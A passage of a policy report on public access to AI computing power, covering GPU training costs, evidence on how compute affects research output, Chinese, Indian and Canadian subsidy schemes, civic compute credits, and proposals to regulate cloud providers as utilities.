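| 160 million | 6 days | 3 days | 2 days | 1 day |
| 1 billion | 77 days | 18 days | 9 days | 4 days |
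| 2.8 billion | 485 days | 71 days | 35 days | 15 days |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 days | 170 days | 77 days | 32 days |

Software made a large difference to these times. With default settings, the 1-billion-parameter model would take 41 days to train on four A100s. Khandelwal and colleagues cut that to 18 days by searching for the best combination of known techniques for saving time and memory. Doubling the GPUs and keeping the default settings would at best have cut it to about 20 days. A laboratory with a good engineer can therefore get as much from four GPUs as another gets from eight, and the second might say it lacks compute.

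### GPUs, acceptance and citations

Papers that use few GPUs can still be accepted at leading conferences. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 5,889 papers on foundation models that eight such conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, and surveyed 229 authors. The median paper used four GPUs, while a few huge projects raised the mean to 46. Only papers on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training, which produces a general model), 13 percent of the total, used significantly more GPUs than the rest.

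Hao and colleagues also examined rejected papers from one conference, ICLR, which publishes them. The rejected papers used somewhat fewer GPUs on average than the accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar. The data are patchy because only about one paper in six states how many GPUs it used. Where the researchers could compare a paper with its author's survey answer, 46 percent of the authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated, often for experiments they left out.

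Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for citations in a larger study, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*. They collected 13,921 papers from three conferences on language processing between 2020 and 2025. For papers with enough detail, they calculated computing capability by multiplying the number of GPUs by their rated speed. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers by this measure had 84 to 90 percent of the total capability but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. After adjusting for topic, year and conference, they found that a paper with ten times the capability ranked about 3.5 percentile points higher for citations.

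Even this small advantage may not come from the GPUs, since famous laboratories attract both chips and citations. However, both studies count only completed research. A doctoral student whose idea needs 1,000 GPUs writes about something else rather than submitting a four-GPU version and being rejected, so the abandoned project never enters the data. Small projects can clearly succeed, but these figures don't measure how many large ones researchers never tried.

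### What extra computing time causes

Comparing groups that won computing time with groups that did not can overstate the effect of an allocation, because strong groups are more likely to win. *Past performance, peer review, and project selection* (2009) covers 1,186 applications for research grants in the social and behavioural sciences. The successful applicants already averaged 4.5 publications, against 2.7 for the others, and had more than twice as many citations. If the grants had had no effect and each group had kept publishing at its earlier rate, the winners would still have published 67 percent more.

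Comparing the winners with their own past doesn't solve the problem, because a group tends to apply when it has a promising idea and has just hired people to pursue it, so its output would probably have risen anyway. Comparisons between universities have a similar flaw. The University of Arkansas' *Supercomputers Increase Research Competitiveness* reports that investment in supercomputers predicts a university's grants and publications well, but the universities that buy supercomputers are also the ones with money and good scientists.

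Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, found a better comparison in the records of XSEDE, the NSF programme that preceded ACCESS. XSEDE's reviewers recommended how much computing time each project needed, without knowing how much was available. Demand always exceeded supply, so staff used a formula to cut the recommendations. If two equally good projects each needed a million hours, one might get 700,000 because it applied in a busy quarter, and the other 900,000 because it applied in a quiet one. That difference would have nothing to do with their quality, so any later difference in output should come from the computing time. The formula also favoured projects with NSF funding, and Boudou and McKeon adjusted for that.

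Across 711 accepted projects, an extra 10 percentage points of the recommended time led to about 15 percent more papers, or roughly one more for the average project, which produced 6.4. Researchers with more time also took up newer and less popular topics. Their papers appeared in journals of similar quality but received fewer citations, which Boudou and McKeon attribute to the unfamiliar subjects. If they are right, judging a programme by citations would undervalue one of the main benefits of generous allocations.

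The estimate is surprisingly large, because the average project already received 90 percent of its recommended time, and raising that to 100 percent would add only 11 percent more hours. One possible reason is that Boudou and McKeon counted papers that credited XSEDE. A chemist with more supercomputer time may write one more paper that uses it and one fewer that doesn't, which would raise the count but not the chemist's total output. They also left out projects with no recorded papers, so they could not measure whether extra time rescues a project that would otherwise fail. Most of the projects were in fields such as materials science and biophysics, so AI researchers might respond differently.

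In *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026) used the arrival of the first computers at American universities to test the effect of access to computing. They traced 2,200 installations at 184 universities up to 1970. Similar universities often got their first machine years apart because of donations and other funding accidents. New York University, for example, installed a UNIVAC I in 1952, while the University of Chicago received the same model in 1958. The study compared subjects that had relied heavily on hand calculation before 1945 with subjects that had not, and looked at how the difference varied between universities with a computer and those still waiting for one. This controls for the general advantages of a strong university, as long as they help all its subjects about equally.

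Ten years after installation, output in the calculation-heavy physical sciences had risen about 15 percent relative to other physical sciences, and their papers received about 22 percent more citations. Scientists had often known for decades what they wanted to calculate. Lewis Fry Richardson set out how to forecast the weather numerically in 1922, but nobody could calculate fast enough to do it until around 1950. Public programmes should therefore look for fields with a backlog of well-defined problems that only computing can solve.

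Later supercomputers also helped some fields much more than others. *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities* (Apon, Ngo and colleagues, 2014) found that a local supercomputer made university departments more efficient at producing research in chemistry, civil engineering and physics, but not in computer science or economics. Chemistry departments with access were twice as efficient as those without, and civil engineering departments were 35 percent more efficient, according to HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015). The result for computer science predates most of the growth in deep learning and may no longer hold.

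Nobody seems to have published a study of this kind on NAIRR, EuroHPC's AI Factories or the UK's AI Research Resource. The review of the NAIRR pilot in NSF's *FY2026 Annual Evaluation Plan* covers a single priority topic and may use interviews, documents and descriptive analysis. That could help NSF improve the service, but would not show what the projects would have achieved without it. *FAIR-Compute* (2026), a study of how the UK shares out research computing, reports that several separate organisations said their allocation rules "work fairly well but we don't know how far from optimum".

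Counting awards doesn't help much either. *After the Award* (2026) notes that a programme may record an account as access even if the researcher can't use it with the relevant data. A hospital scientist might receive $10,000 of credit and then learn that she may not upload patient records. Programmes could at least record whether people use their awards, for how long and with what results. A lottery among medium-sized requests of similar quality would provide better evidence, because chance alone would decide who received an award.

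### Which research needs a large cluster

The case for a public entitlement to compute is strongest for pre-training experiments. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on eight A100s for 77 days takes about 14,800 GPU-hours, so the 50,000 GPU-hours in NAIRR's sample request would cover three runs. A team needs at least two runs to compare a new method with the old one. Even then, a model of this size has only a hundredth as many parameters as SK Telecom's A.X K2.

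The public loses out when universities can't run these comparisons. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images with text. Researchers at first attributed its success largely to its training objective, and controlled experiments showed only years later that the objective mattered less than they had thought. In the meantime, others may have built on the wrong explanation.

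Some training doesn't need a single large machine. CHTC's *Breaking the GPU Bottleneck* (2026) describes a NAIRR project at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the Morgridge Institute that breaks training into small jobs and sends them to computers around the country. This approach should work best for training many separate small models, because the chips that train one large model have to exchange data constantly.

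Most academic AI research needs less compute. Between 70 and 80 percent of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents used GPUs for running models, training small ones or fine-tuning (training a finished model further to adapt it). Four to eight good GPUs are often enough for this work, and a shorter queue at the university's own cluster may help more than an award of time on a national one.

Scientists in other fields who want to use AI may need colleagues more than compute. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) cites a study by Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier, who found that social capital, roughly a researcher's contacts and collaborators, did more to drive the adoption of AI than access to compute did. A biologist who knows machine-learning researchers can find out from them which model suits her data and who can help her run it. NAIRR's free computing hours are also of little use to a team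 without a grant to pay its staff, and such grants are getting harder to win in the United States. NSF's total funding held steady in fiscal year 2025, but the agency made about 20 percent fewer new grants, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26 to 19 percent.

A team can study the weights of an open model on a few GPUs, but it can't study the inner workings of a closed model without the company's consent, however many public chips it can use. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend third-party audits and structured access, in which companies let outsiders examine their systems under agreed conditions. A legal duty to provide such access could do more than a new supercomputer to help researchers check companies' claims about their best models.

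Falling costs ease the shortage for researchers whose goals stay the same. Repeating a 2020 experiment gets cheaper every year, and according to Chen and colleagues, the hardware used for the median language-processing paper with usable data became about 14 times as powerful between 2020 and 2025. But the compute used to train notable models has been doubling roughly every five months, or increasing about 4,000-fold over five years. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures hardware speed and the second measures the total calculation in a training run, but longer runs can explain only a small part of the gap.

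A linguist who fine-tunes small models finds it easier each year to get enough compute, and a fixed allowance of GPU-hours would meet that need for a long time. A researcher testing whether a finding holds for the largest models falls further behind each year. She would need an allowance that grew several-fold annually, or a company willing to run the experiment for her.

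## Vouchers, subsidised prices and reserved capacity

A government can help people get computing time without owning a supercomputer itself. It can pay part of their cloud bill, negotiate a lower price with private providers, or require the owners of data centres to set some capacity aside. China, India and Canada already subsidise computing in this way, mostly for companies.

Subsidising a company's computing is harder to justify than subsidising a scientist's, because the company keeps the profits. One argument for doing so is that banks are reluctant to lend to a start-up against a model it has yet to train. Another is that other firms learn from the start-up's work even if it fails. Neither argument applies to a firm that would have rented the chips without a subsidy, and officials can't easily tell which firms those are.

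### How a Chinese computing voucher works

At least 17 Chinese city governments have promised computing vouchers to start-ups, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000, according to Silicon UK's *China Offers Start-Ups AI Computing Vouchers*. American export controls had made advanced chips scarce and expensive in China.

Suppose a company in Shenzhen needs 4 million yuan (about $560,000) of chip time to train a model that reads X-rays. It has to choose a provider from the city's register. The science and technology bureau, 深圳市科技创新局 (2025), admits any local provider with a telecoms licence, software that logs use, and at least 300 petaflops of 16-bit computing, roughly the rated speed of 300 H100s. The company signs a contract and then applies for a voucher. According to the bureau's guide for applicants, 深圳市科技创新局 (2025), the voucher is worth up to 50 percent of the contract, or 60 percent for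 firms less than a year old.

The company gets its discount immediately by paying the provider 2 million yuan and giving it a voucher for the other 2 million, which the provider must wait to redeem. Once the work is finished, the provider submits the voucher with invoices, bank records and evidence of what the company trained. An expired voucher is worth nothing. The bureau commissions a check, publishes the result for objections and then pays. Its redemption rules allow 60 working days for this process, excluding some special stages (深圳市科技创新局, 2026).

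In other places, companies have to wait for the subsidy. Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the capital, reimburses firms after they have paid their bills. Under 北京经济技术开发区's *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026), a firm that rented chips in January 2026 could not apply until 31 August. A start-up short of cash may not be able to wait that long. E-Town has since opened a platform that pays a separate subsidy in real time for the use of finished models, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing E-Town Launches Real-Time Subsidy Platform for Model Vouchers*.

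Shanghai offers vouchers for chip time, for the use of other companies' models and for training data, and it reportedly covers up to 80 percent of some firms' rent. Its budget for computing vouchers was 600 million yuan when Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* appeared. By March 2026 the city was allocating 1 billion yuan a year to them, according to GMT8 Press's *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (2026).

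The table compares four other schemes. The last column divides the cap by the subsidy rate.

| Scheme | Largest share of the bill | Cap per firm | Spending needed to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 50 percent (60 percent for new firms) | 10 million yuan | 20 million yuan |
| Longgang, a district of Shenzhen (2026 draft) | 50 percent | 20 million yuan | 40 million yuan |
| Beijing E-Town | 30 percent of GPU rent | 20 million yuan | 67 million yuan |
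| Jiangxi province | 20 percent | 1 million yuan | 5 million yuan |

The largest sums go to firms that can spend the most, although local governments often present vouchers as help for small firms. In 2024 the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau (深圳市科技创新局) capped vouchers at 3 million yuan a year for small and medium-sized firms and 2 million for larger ones. By October 2025 it had a single cap of 10 million and required at least 500,000 yuan of spending a year. A firm that spends 20 million yuan can now get half of it back, but a two-person firm that spends 400,000 gets nothing. In E-Town, five firms receiving the maximum would use up the annual budget of 100 million yuan. Small users can qualify more easily in Jiangxi, where the minimum payout of 10,000 yuan requires only 50,000 yuan of spending at the full rate. Shanghai gives eligible firms in its "AI towns" vouchers worth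 up to 1 million yuan each, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025).

### Audits, logs and false sales

Vouchers give providers and customers a reason to invent sales. If a cloud company sold 20 million yuan of chip time to its own subsidiary, the city would pay 10 million and the other 10 million would stay within the group. Shenzhen therefore rejects vouchers where the two sides have ties of investment or control, and bars registered providers from holding vouchers. In Beijing, 北京市经济和信息化局's *算力券政策申报说明* goes further and requires that the provider and customer have no shared ownership, no directors or senior managers in common and no agreement to split revenue.

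Shanghai checks most closely how firms use subsidised computing power. Its 2026 rules, set out in 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), require an accountant's audit and a list of every computing job, timed to the second. Firms must bring the original log files to the review so that inspectors can look up any job on the spot. In the sample form, a firm rents 128 chips for 90 days (11,520 chip-days) and uses 10,190 chip-days, or 88 percent. Firms that break the rules must return the money.

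Logs can show that the chips were busy, but not whether the work was useful. They also would not reveal an inflated price. Two unrelated firms could sign a contract for twice the market rate, collect half from the city and settle the difference privately. Comparing each contract with the going rate for the same chip would catch the cruder cases.

Firms can also try to claim twice. A company in Longgang, for example, might seek half its computing bill from the district and half from the city, so that it pays nothing. Shenzhen's checklist for reviewers, 深圳市科技创新局's *2026年度深圳市训力券形式审查要点*, requires them to reject a project if its other public subsidies for computing exceed 50 percent of the contract. It is harder to police firms that move between cities. *警惕算力招商内卷* (王, 朱 and 陆, 2026), an investigation for the state magazine Outlook Weekly, quotes an official who worries that some firms open a local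 branch just for the subsidy. The city then pays for computing that the firm might have done elsewhere.

### When the budget or the chips run out

Under 江西省发展改革委's *江西省算力券（数据券）管理办法* (2026), in force since August, Jiangxi pays voucher claims once a year and lowers the rate if they exceed its budget. If valid claims came to 30 million yuan and the budget was 20 million, a proportional cut would reduce the rate from 20 percent to about 13 percent. A firm that had already spent 5 million yuan renting chips would get back about 667,000 yuan instead of the 1 million it expected. Shenzhen also limits its vouchers to what the annual research budget allows, so meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee a voucher.

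Some cities, by contrast, have more vouchers or computing capacity than local firms need. 王 and colleagues found that a manufacturing city in the Yangtze delta copied its neighbours' vouchers for fear of falling behind, then could not give them all out because local firms needed little computing. Another place built a large computing centre, but local demand was less than a third of its capacity. The manager of a state-owned centre said that it had to offer cheap computing to attract firms to the area, although the subsidy went to users. The centre covered its running costs but not the depreciation of its chips, so the public paid part of the cost through the state company's losses.

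Vouchers don't increase the supply of chips, as Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, pointed out in OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing vouchers to its underpowered start-ups*. The shortage has continued. Tencent's capital spending rose by only 3 percent in 2025, mainly because the company could not buy enough GPUs, according to 杨 (2026) in *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂*. When supply is fixed, a start-up with a voucher can outbid one without, and providers may keep part of the subsidy by raising their prices. Cheng (2026) reports in *China explores 'token banks' for SMEs* that the industry ministry now wants to pilot computing "banks" and "supermarkets" for small firms, with a broadly accessible service by the end of 2028. If many chips are idle, pooling spare capacity could help more than another voucher.

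### India's pooled chips

India subsidises the hourly price instead. The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) for AI in general, according to Digital India, a government website. Private cloud companies bid to supply GPUs, the government lists them on a portal, and start-ups and academics with approved projects rent them at a reduced price. In the first round, 10 technically qualified bidders offered 18,693 GPUs at an average of 115.85 rupees an hour, 42 percent below market prices, according to a ministerial reply to India's upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2025). Much of the saving therefore came from competition between bidders, before any subsidy.

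Officials usually quote a rate of 65 rupees an hour, about 75 US cents, but this average includes chips much slower than the H100. An H100 cost users 92 rupees an hour in July 2025, according to The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025). The lowest on-demand bid for one was 153 rupees, according to the website veda.ng, which cites the government's price table. These figures imply that the state paid about 40 percent of the price.

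A minister told parliament in March 2026 that the IndiaAI Mission's pool had 38,231 GPUs and that the mission had approved 190 projects, according to New Kerala's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Government bodies had 78 of the projects, and start-ups and small firms had 46. The government's press office, PIB, had announced 20,000 more GPUs in February.

These totals overstate what people can use, because a chip can join the pool before anyone has installed it. In June 2025, about 17,300 of 34,333 approved GPUs were installed, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission* (2025). A later letter from IndiaAI to the providers listed 33,099 committed GPUs, according to veda.ng, which cites the Economic Times. The mission had assigned 12,638 of them to users, who were running 7,418.

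A lack of money doesn't seem to be the main reason chips are idle. If the state pays 40 percent of the price and users pay an average of 65 rupees an hour, the subsidy is about 43 rupees an hour. Running all 38,231 GPUs for a year would cost the state 14.5 billion rupees, about a seventh of the mission's budget. The chips may be idle because approvals are slow or because the chips on offer don't match those that users want.

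A few model developers have gained the most. Sarvam, a start-up building Indian language models, received 4,096 H100s and a subsidy of 987 million rupees, again 40 percent of the project's 2.47 billion cost, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. At the lowest monthly bid for an H100, the project's full budget would pay for all 4,096 chips for about six months. The mission chose only 12 start-ups from more than 500 proposals to build models, according to PIB. Concentrating the chips makes sense if the aim is to train competitive Indian models, but hundreds of other applicants got none of this support.

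Approving each project also helps guard against resale. When the scheme began, the global price of a GPU-hour was $2.50 to $3, according to Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*. A user who paid 92 rupees, about $1.07, for an hour on an H100 could double the money by charging a foreign company to run its jobs there. Approval alone doesn't prevent this, so the government would also have to check what people run.

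### Canada's fund for company computing

Canada repays part of what small and medium-sized companies spend on cloud computing for AI. Its AI Compute Access Fund has up to 300 million Canadian dollars for projects with computing costs between $100,000 and $5 million. It covers two-thirds of the cost on a Canadian cloud and half on a foreign one, according to the *AI Compute Access Fund* page from ISED, the federal industry department. Companies sign an agreement, report annually and can claim reimbursement up to four times a year, according to helloDarwin's *AI Compute Access Fund*.

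The higher subsidy rate for Canadian clouds protects local providers more than it may appear to, because they can charge up to 50 percent more than American providers without losing a subsidised customer on price. A company that rents $1 million of computing from an American provider pays $500,000 itself, and the government pays the other $500,000. If a Canadian provider charges $1.5 million for the same work, the company still pays $500,000, but the government pays $1 million. The government's extra $500,000 buys the company no additional computing, though Canada may want domestic capacity enough to pay for it.

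The Government of Canada (2026) announced the first 44 projects on 12 May. They share $66 million, an average of $1.5 million each. That leaves $234 million, enough for another 156 projects at that average. According to ProposalForge's *AI Compute Access Fund*, the largest awards were about $3.4 million, close to the maximum under the fund's rules.

The fund stopped taking applications on 31 July 2025, more than nine months before it announced those awards. A firm founded in August 2025 has therefore had no chance to apply, even though over three-quarters of the money was still unassigned in May. A company that wins support has to pay its cloud bill before it can claim reimbursement. The invoices make it harder to invent spending, but ISED still has to judge whether the computing served the approved project.

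### Goodman's civic compute credits

All these subsidies depend on public budgets. In *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, Rutgers University law professor Ellen Goodman (2026) asks whether hyperscalers should have to set aside "civic compute credits" when they build data centres. Nonprofits, local governments and educational institutions would use the credits as they chose. Goodman is responding to the Meta chief's promise of superintelligence for everyone, and argues that people can't have that freedom while a few companies decide who gets the computing. Her main remedies are public computing, disclosure and duties to serve customers without discrimination.

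Her model is cable television. An American cable company needed a local government's permission to run its wires along the streets, and in return the government could require it to carry public, educational and governmental (PEG) channels. Residents made their own programmes, schools broadcast lessons and councils televised their meetings. Federal law generally kept the cable company from controlling the content of these channels. Goodman also mentions the broadcast channels that the Federal Communications Commission reserved for noncommercial use.

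Data centres need local permission and often receive tax breaks, so governments have something to bargain with. But American courts require the conditions on a building permit to be related to the project's effects and roughly proportionate to them. A town can make a developer pay for the roads its lorries damage, but it would have more trouble showing that free computing time for schools makes up for noise or water use. A state could more safely attach that requirement to a tax break, which the company is free to refuse.

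### One percent of a 100-megawatt data centre

Goodman doesn't propose a percentage, but a set-aside of 1 percent shows the scale. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts and uses Nvidia B200 chips. Each chip, with its share of the server and network, needs about 2 kilowatts, and cooling and other losses add a quarter, for a total of 2.5 kilowatts. If the chips are available 90 percent of the time, then

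100,000 kW / 2.5 kW = 40,000 chips

1 percent of 40,000 = 400 chips

400 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 = 3.15 million chip-hours a year

At 3 kilowatts per chip, the set-aside would be 333 chips instead of 400. In 8-bit arithmetic, 400 B200s have the computing power of about 900 H100s, more than half the capacity of the federal machines on NAIRR's list. The 400 chips are also nearly four-fifths as many as the 512 that South Korea is lending to its free AI services. One percent of a single large site would therefore be a substantial public resource.

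The set-aside would also cost the company about $14 million a year at $2 per H100-hour. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' revenue estimate for a site of this size implies a figure closer to $24 million. The comparison with cable is weak here because a cable operator lost little by giving away a spare channel, while a data centre can usually sell its chip-hours. The company might accept a smaller tax break in exchange, or build somewhere else. A school district might prefer $14 million in cash, which it could spend on teachers.

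Chip-hours can be used away from the data centre that supplies them. If the credits stayed local, a county of 10,000 people that hosted this site would receive 315 chip-hours per resident each year, far more than its schools and charities could use, while a city without a data centre would get none. A state or national pool would spread the credits more evenly, but people living next to the site would then receive less in return for hosting it.

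The timing of the hours matters as much as the number. A company could meet a yearly quota with spare capacity at night, which would suit a university's training run but not a daytime school class. A rule could require 400 chips at all times, or let people trade one daytime hour for several at night. It should also set the quota as a share of the site's current chips. Otherwise, if the company replaced its chips after four years, the schools could be left with the old ones. Enforcing the rule would require the disclosures that Goodman wants anyway, including how much capacity a company controls, who gets it and at what price.

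If demand exceeded the reserved hours, someone would have to decide, for example, whether a city's flood model or a charity's translation service got them. A public body or the users should make that decision, because leaving it to the company would give back the control that the set-aside was meant to remove. Unclaimed hours are easier to handle, since a data centre could sell them until the users needed them, much as US cable law lets operators use idle public, educational and governmental (PEG) channels under local rules.

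The credits would need a ban on resale and a check on who benefits, since a company could set up a nonprofit to get credits for its commercial jobs. Logs like Shanghai's would help, but detailed logs of a legal charity's work could expose its clients. Recording the user, the number of chips and the time, but not the contents of the work, would be a fair compromise.

### Voluntary pools

People can also pool computing power voluntarily, without a subsidy or a legal duty, as in National Compute, a grid announced in October 2026. Such a pool can use chips that would otherwise sit idle, and it can start before any legislature has acted. But owners can normally withdraw their machines, and they are most likely to want them back when everyone else needs them too. An outsider with an urgent project has no claim on the pool unless its members have agreed to one. A hospital using the pool would also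 have to trust the owner of the machine that runs its job.

The Inference Cooperative is a small group that offers its members access to AI models. On 25 November 2026 the members approved a working group to look for computing infrastructure that suits their needs and values, according to its *Compute Working Group* document. Any member can join the working group, which must send monthly updates, and the membership must approve any change of infrastructure. If members can't agree on a proposal, the working group goes dormant until there is "real demand".

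Members of a computing cooperative have a say over whose machines they use, unlike customers of a commercial chatbot, but they aren't guaranteed any amount of computing. The cooperative also has no taxpayers or large cloud companies to call on if its costs rise. In a small cooperative, members may notice when someone uses far more than a fair share. A cooperative with a million members would need meters, quotas and staff to enforce them, much like any other provider.

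## Regulating cloud providers as utilities

A government can also regulate the terms on which cloud companies sell computing, while leaving it in private hands and subsidising nobody. Electricity, water and telephone companies have long been regulated as utilities, which typically means they must serve everyone in their area at prices that a public body reviews. Engineers suggested treating computing the same way in the 1960s, four decades before Amazon launched its cloud business.

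### The computer utility and the Computer Inquiries

A typical IBM mainframe cost about $30,000 a month to rent in the mid-1960s, so few organisations had one. Time-sharing spread the cost among many users, who connected from terminals over telephone lines. The machine switched between them so quickly that each seemed to have it to themselves. Robert Fano, who ran an early time-sharing project at MIT, compared it to an electricity network, and people began to call the idea the computer utility. Werbach (2011), in *The Network Utility*, quotes Martin Greenberger's 1964 prediction that such services might be as common as the telephone by 2000. Analysts expected the time-sharing market to grow from $70 million in 1968 to over $1 billion in 1973. The market fell short of that forecast, and personal computers later gave people their own machines.

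The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated long-distance telephone service, opened the first of its three Computer Inquiries in 1966. Time-sharing companies depended on telephone lines and might become utilities themselves. In 1971 the FCC decided not to regulate data processing, since many firms already competed to sell it. But a large telephone company could enter the business only through a separate company, which made it harder for it to favour its own computer service or pay for that service out of telephone bills.

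Some services mixed communication with data processing, and the FCC struggled to classify them. In its second inquiry, which ended in 1980, it separated basic services, which carry a customer's information without changing it, from enhanced services, which do more. Only basic services remained under common carriage, a legal duty to serve everyone on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Congress adopted much the same distinction in 1996, as Yoo explains in *Common Carriage's Domain* (2018). Under the 1996 law, a company that stores, processes or retrieves information for customers over a network sells an "information service". Cloud computing fits that description, so the FCC probably can't make cloud providers common carriers unless Congress changes the law.

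Werbach thinks the FCC's original decision was wise, given how well the computer industry did over the next 40 years. But he argues that cloud platforms can function as utilities and that the FCC should return to the issues it set aside, including reliability and customers' control of their data. The history partly supports him. The FCC regulated the telephone line, which had little competition, so that companies could compete in the services that relied on it. AI developers now depend on cloud providers much as time-sharing companies depended on AT&T, although they have more suppliers to choose from.

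### A duty to serve

Suppose a start-up rents 1,000 H100 chips from a large cloud provider for a year to train a model for lawyers. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the rental costs $17.5 million. The provider also sells its own legal assistant, so it competes with the start-up and could hurt it by declining to renew the contract.

Under a duty to serve, a large cloud provider would have to accept any lawful and reasonable request from a customer who can pay. In *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025) object to cloud companies deciding alone whom to cut off. Their examples include Amazon's suspension of the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Amazon said that Parler couldn't effectively remove posts inciting violence. Any workable duty needs exceptions for crime, non-payment and threats to security, and a provider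 that wants to get rid of a competitor will look for an exception that justifies cutting it off. The regulator would therefore need to hear complaints quickly, since a start-up that loses access to its chips for six months may go out of business before it can win its case.

A duty to serve is harder to apply when chips are scarce. An electricity company with such a duty builds enough capacity to meet expected demand and recovers the cost from its customers, but a cloud provider can't always buy the chips it needs. If 1,000 chips become free and customers want 3,000, a proportional split gives a start-up that requested 1,000 only 333, which may be too few to finish its model in time. A hyperscaler could also reserve chips for its own model before counting any as free. The duty would have little effect unless the hyperscaler's own AI team were subject to the same allocation rules as its customers.

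### Non-discrimination

A non-discrimination rule requires a provider to offer similar customers the same prices, quality and priority, and to treat its own businesses and partners no better. American railways once gave Standard Oil secret rebates of up to 50 percent while farmers paid full price, and Nie and colleagues see a parallel in the private discounts that cloud companies give to AI developers. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a blueprint for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, cites a more direct example. According to a January 2025 report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, one hyperscaler had given a start-up lower priority for scarce chips to serve a large AI partner.

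The rule depends on which customers count as similar. An AI developer that commits to 200,000 chips for five years helps the provider finance a new data centre, which justifies some discount. The start-up, with 1,000 chips for one year, can't offer the same help. Yoo describes a telecommunications case in which an American court accepted that a package negotiated for a large customer's particular needs was a different product from the standard one. A hyperscaler could make the same argument about nearly every big AI contract.

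Yoo also shows that the rule can fail even when the provider obeys it. Suppose the hyperscaler raises its price from $2 to $3 per chip-hour for everyone, including its own AI team, and both the team and the start-up use 1,000 chips continuously. Each pays $8.76 million more a year, but the AI team's money goes to the cloud division of the same company, so the parent loses nothing. The start-up has to raise its prices or accept lower profits.

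European competition authorities have used a margin-squeeze test against a similar tactic by telephone companies. Under this test, the hyperscaler would fail if it could not make a profit on its legal assistant while paying the same cloud price as outsiders. For example, it would fail if the assistant sold for $30 a month and the computing cost $35 at the outsiders' price. The regulator would need to see the company's internal accounts, but would not have to set the price of a chip-hour.

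### Price control

Price control deals with high prices directly. Regulators traditionally set a utility's prices by adding up its running costs, annual depreciation and a fair return on its invested capital, then dividing the total by expected sales. American law allows price control for many kinds of business, as long as the company can still earn a reasonable return. In *Munn v. Illinois*, decided in the 1870s, the Supreme Court let Illinois set the rates of grain elevators, and in 1934 it stopped requiring that a regulated business belong to a special public category, according to Werbach.

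The method suits power lines better than AI chips. Imagine that an installed chip costs $30,000, lasts four years, costs $2,500 a year to run and is in use 80 percent of the time. With equal depreciation each year and a 10 percent return on the undepreciated cost, the calculation gives

First year: ($7,500 + $2,500 + $3,000) / 7,008 hours = $1.86 an hour

Fourth year: ($7,500 + $2,500 + $750) / 7,008 hours = $1.53 an hour

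But the price of a fixed amount of computing has recently fallen by about a third a year. If the market price starts at $2, it will be about 60 cents by the fourth year, and nobody will pay the regulated price of $1.53. An electricity company can recover the cost of a power line over decades because the homes it serves have no other line. The regulator could instead allow half the chip's cost as depreciation in the first year, but that would raise the first year's price to $2.93, well above the market price of $2.

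In a shortage, the regulated price may instead be too low. If customers would pay $3 an hour and the regulator holds the price at $1.86, they will ask for more chips than the provider has, and some will try to resell their share. Providers may also build less if a regulator limits their profits in good years and leaves them with the losses on idle chips in bad ones. The usual formula also allows a company more profit when it spends more on equipment, so a hyperscaler that designs its own chips could gain by charging its cloud division an inflated price for them.

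### Portability and interconnection

Customers have less need of a regulator if they can easily switch cloud providers. *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, published by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, lists obstacles to switching that competition authorities have found in several countries, including incompatible technical interfaces, the bundling of cloud services with office software, large discounts, and high egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their clouds. Ramzanali points out that hyperscalers charge nothing for moving data in.

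The egress fee may be a minor obstacle for an AI developer. Moving 2 petabytes of training data at an illustrative 5 cents per gigabyte would cost the start-up $100,000, or less than 1 percent of its yearly bill. Many providers also offer discounts to customers who commit to spending a set amount. If the start-up had a 25 percent discount and moved half its work elsewhere, it could miss its spending target and lose up to $4.4 million a year in savings. If its engineers had written their software for Amazon's or Google's own chips, they would also have to adapt it to run on Nvidia's.

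Interconnection goes further than portability because it lets a customer use several clouds together. Ramzanali describes a life science company that stores its data with Amazon, analyses it with Microsoft's tools, trains models on cheaper chips at the smaller provider CoreWeave and offers the finished models through Google. Interconnection requires shared technical standards, and a regulator that chose them too early could hold back better designs. Sending very large amounts of data between data centres also takes a long time, whatever the law requires. A customer's right to leave is of little use if every other provider's chips are fully booked.

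### Structural separation

The rules so far are meant to stop the hyperscaler from acting on its interest in harming the start-up. Structural separation removes that interest, because it forbids the owner of infrastructure from competing with the customers who depend on it. Congress separated railways from coal mining in 1906, and American law has long kept banks out of most other businesses. If the hyperscaler had to sell its cloud division, the new owner would have no legal assistant to protect. A ban on ownership is also easier to enforce than rules that require someone to examine thousands of contracts.

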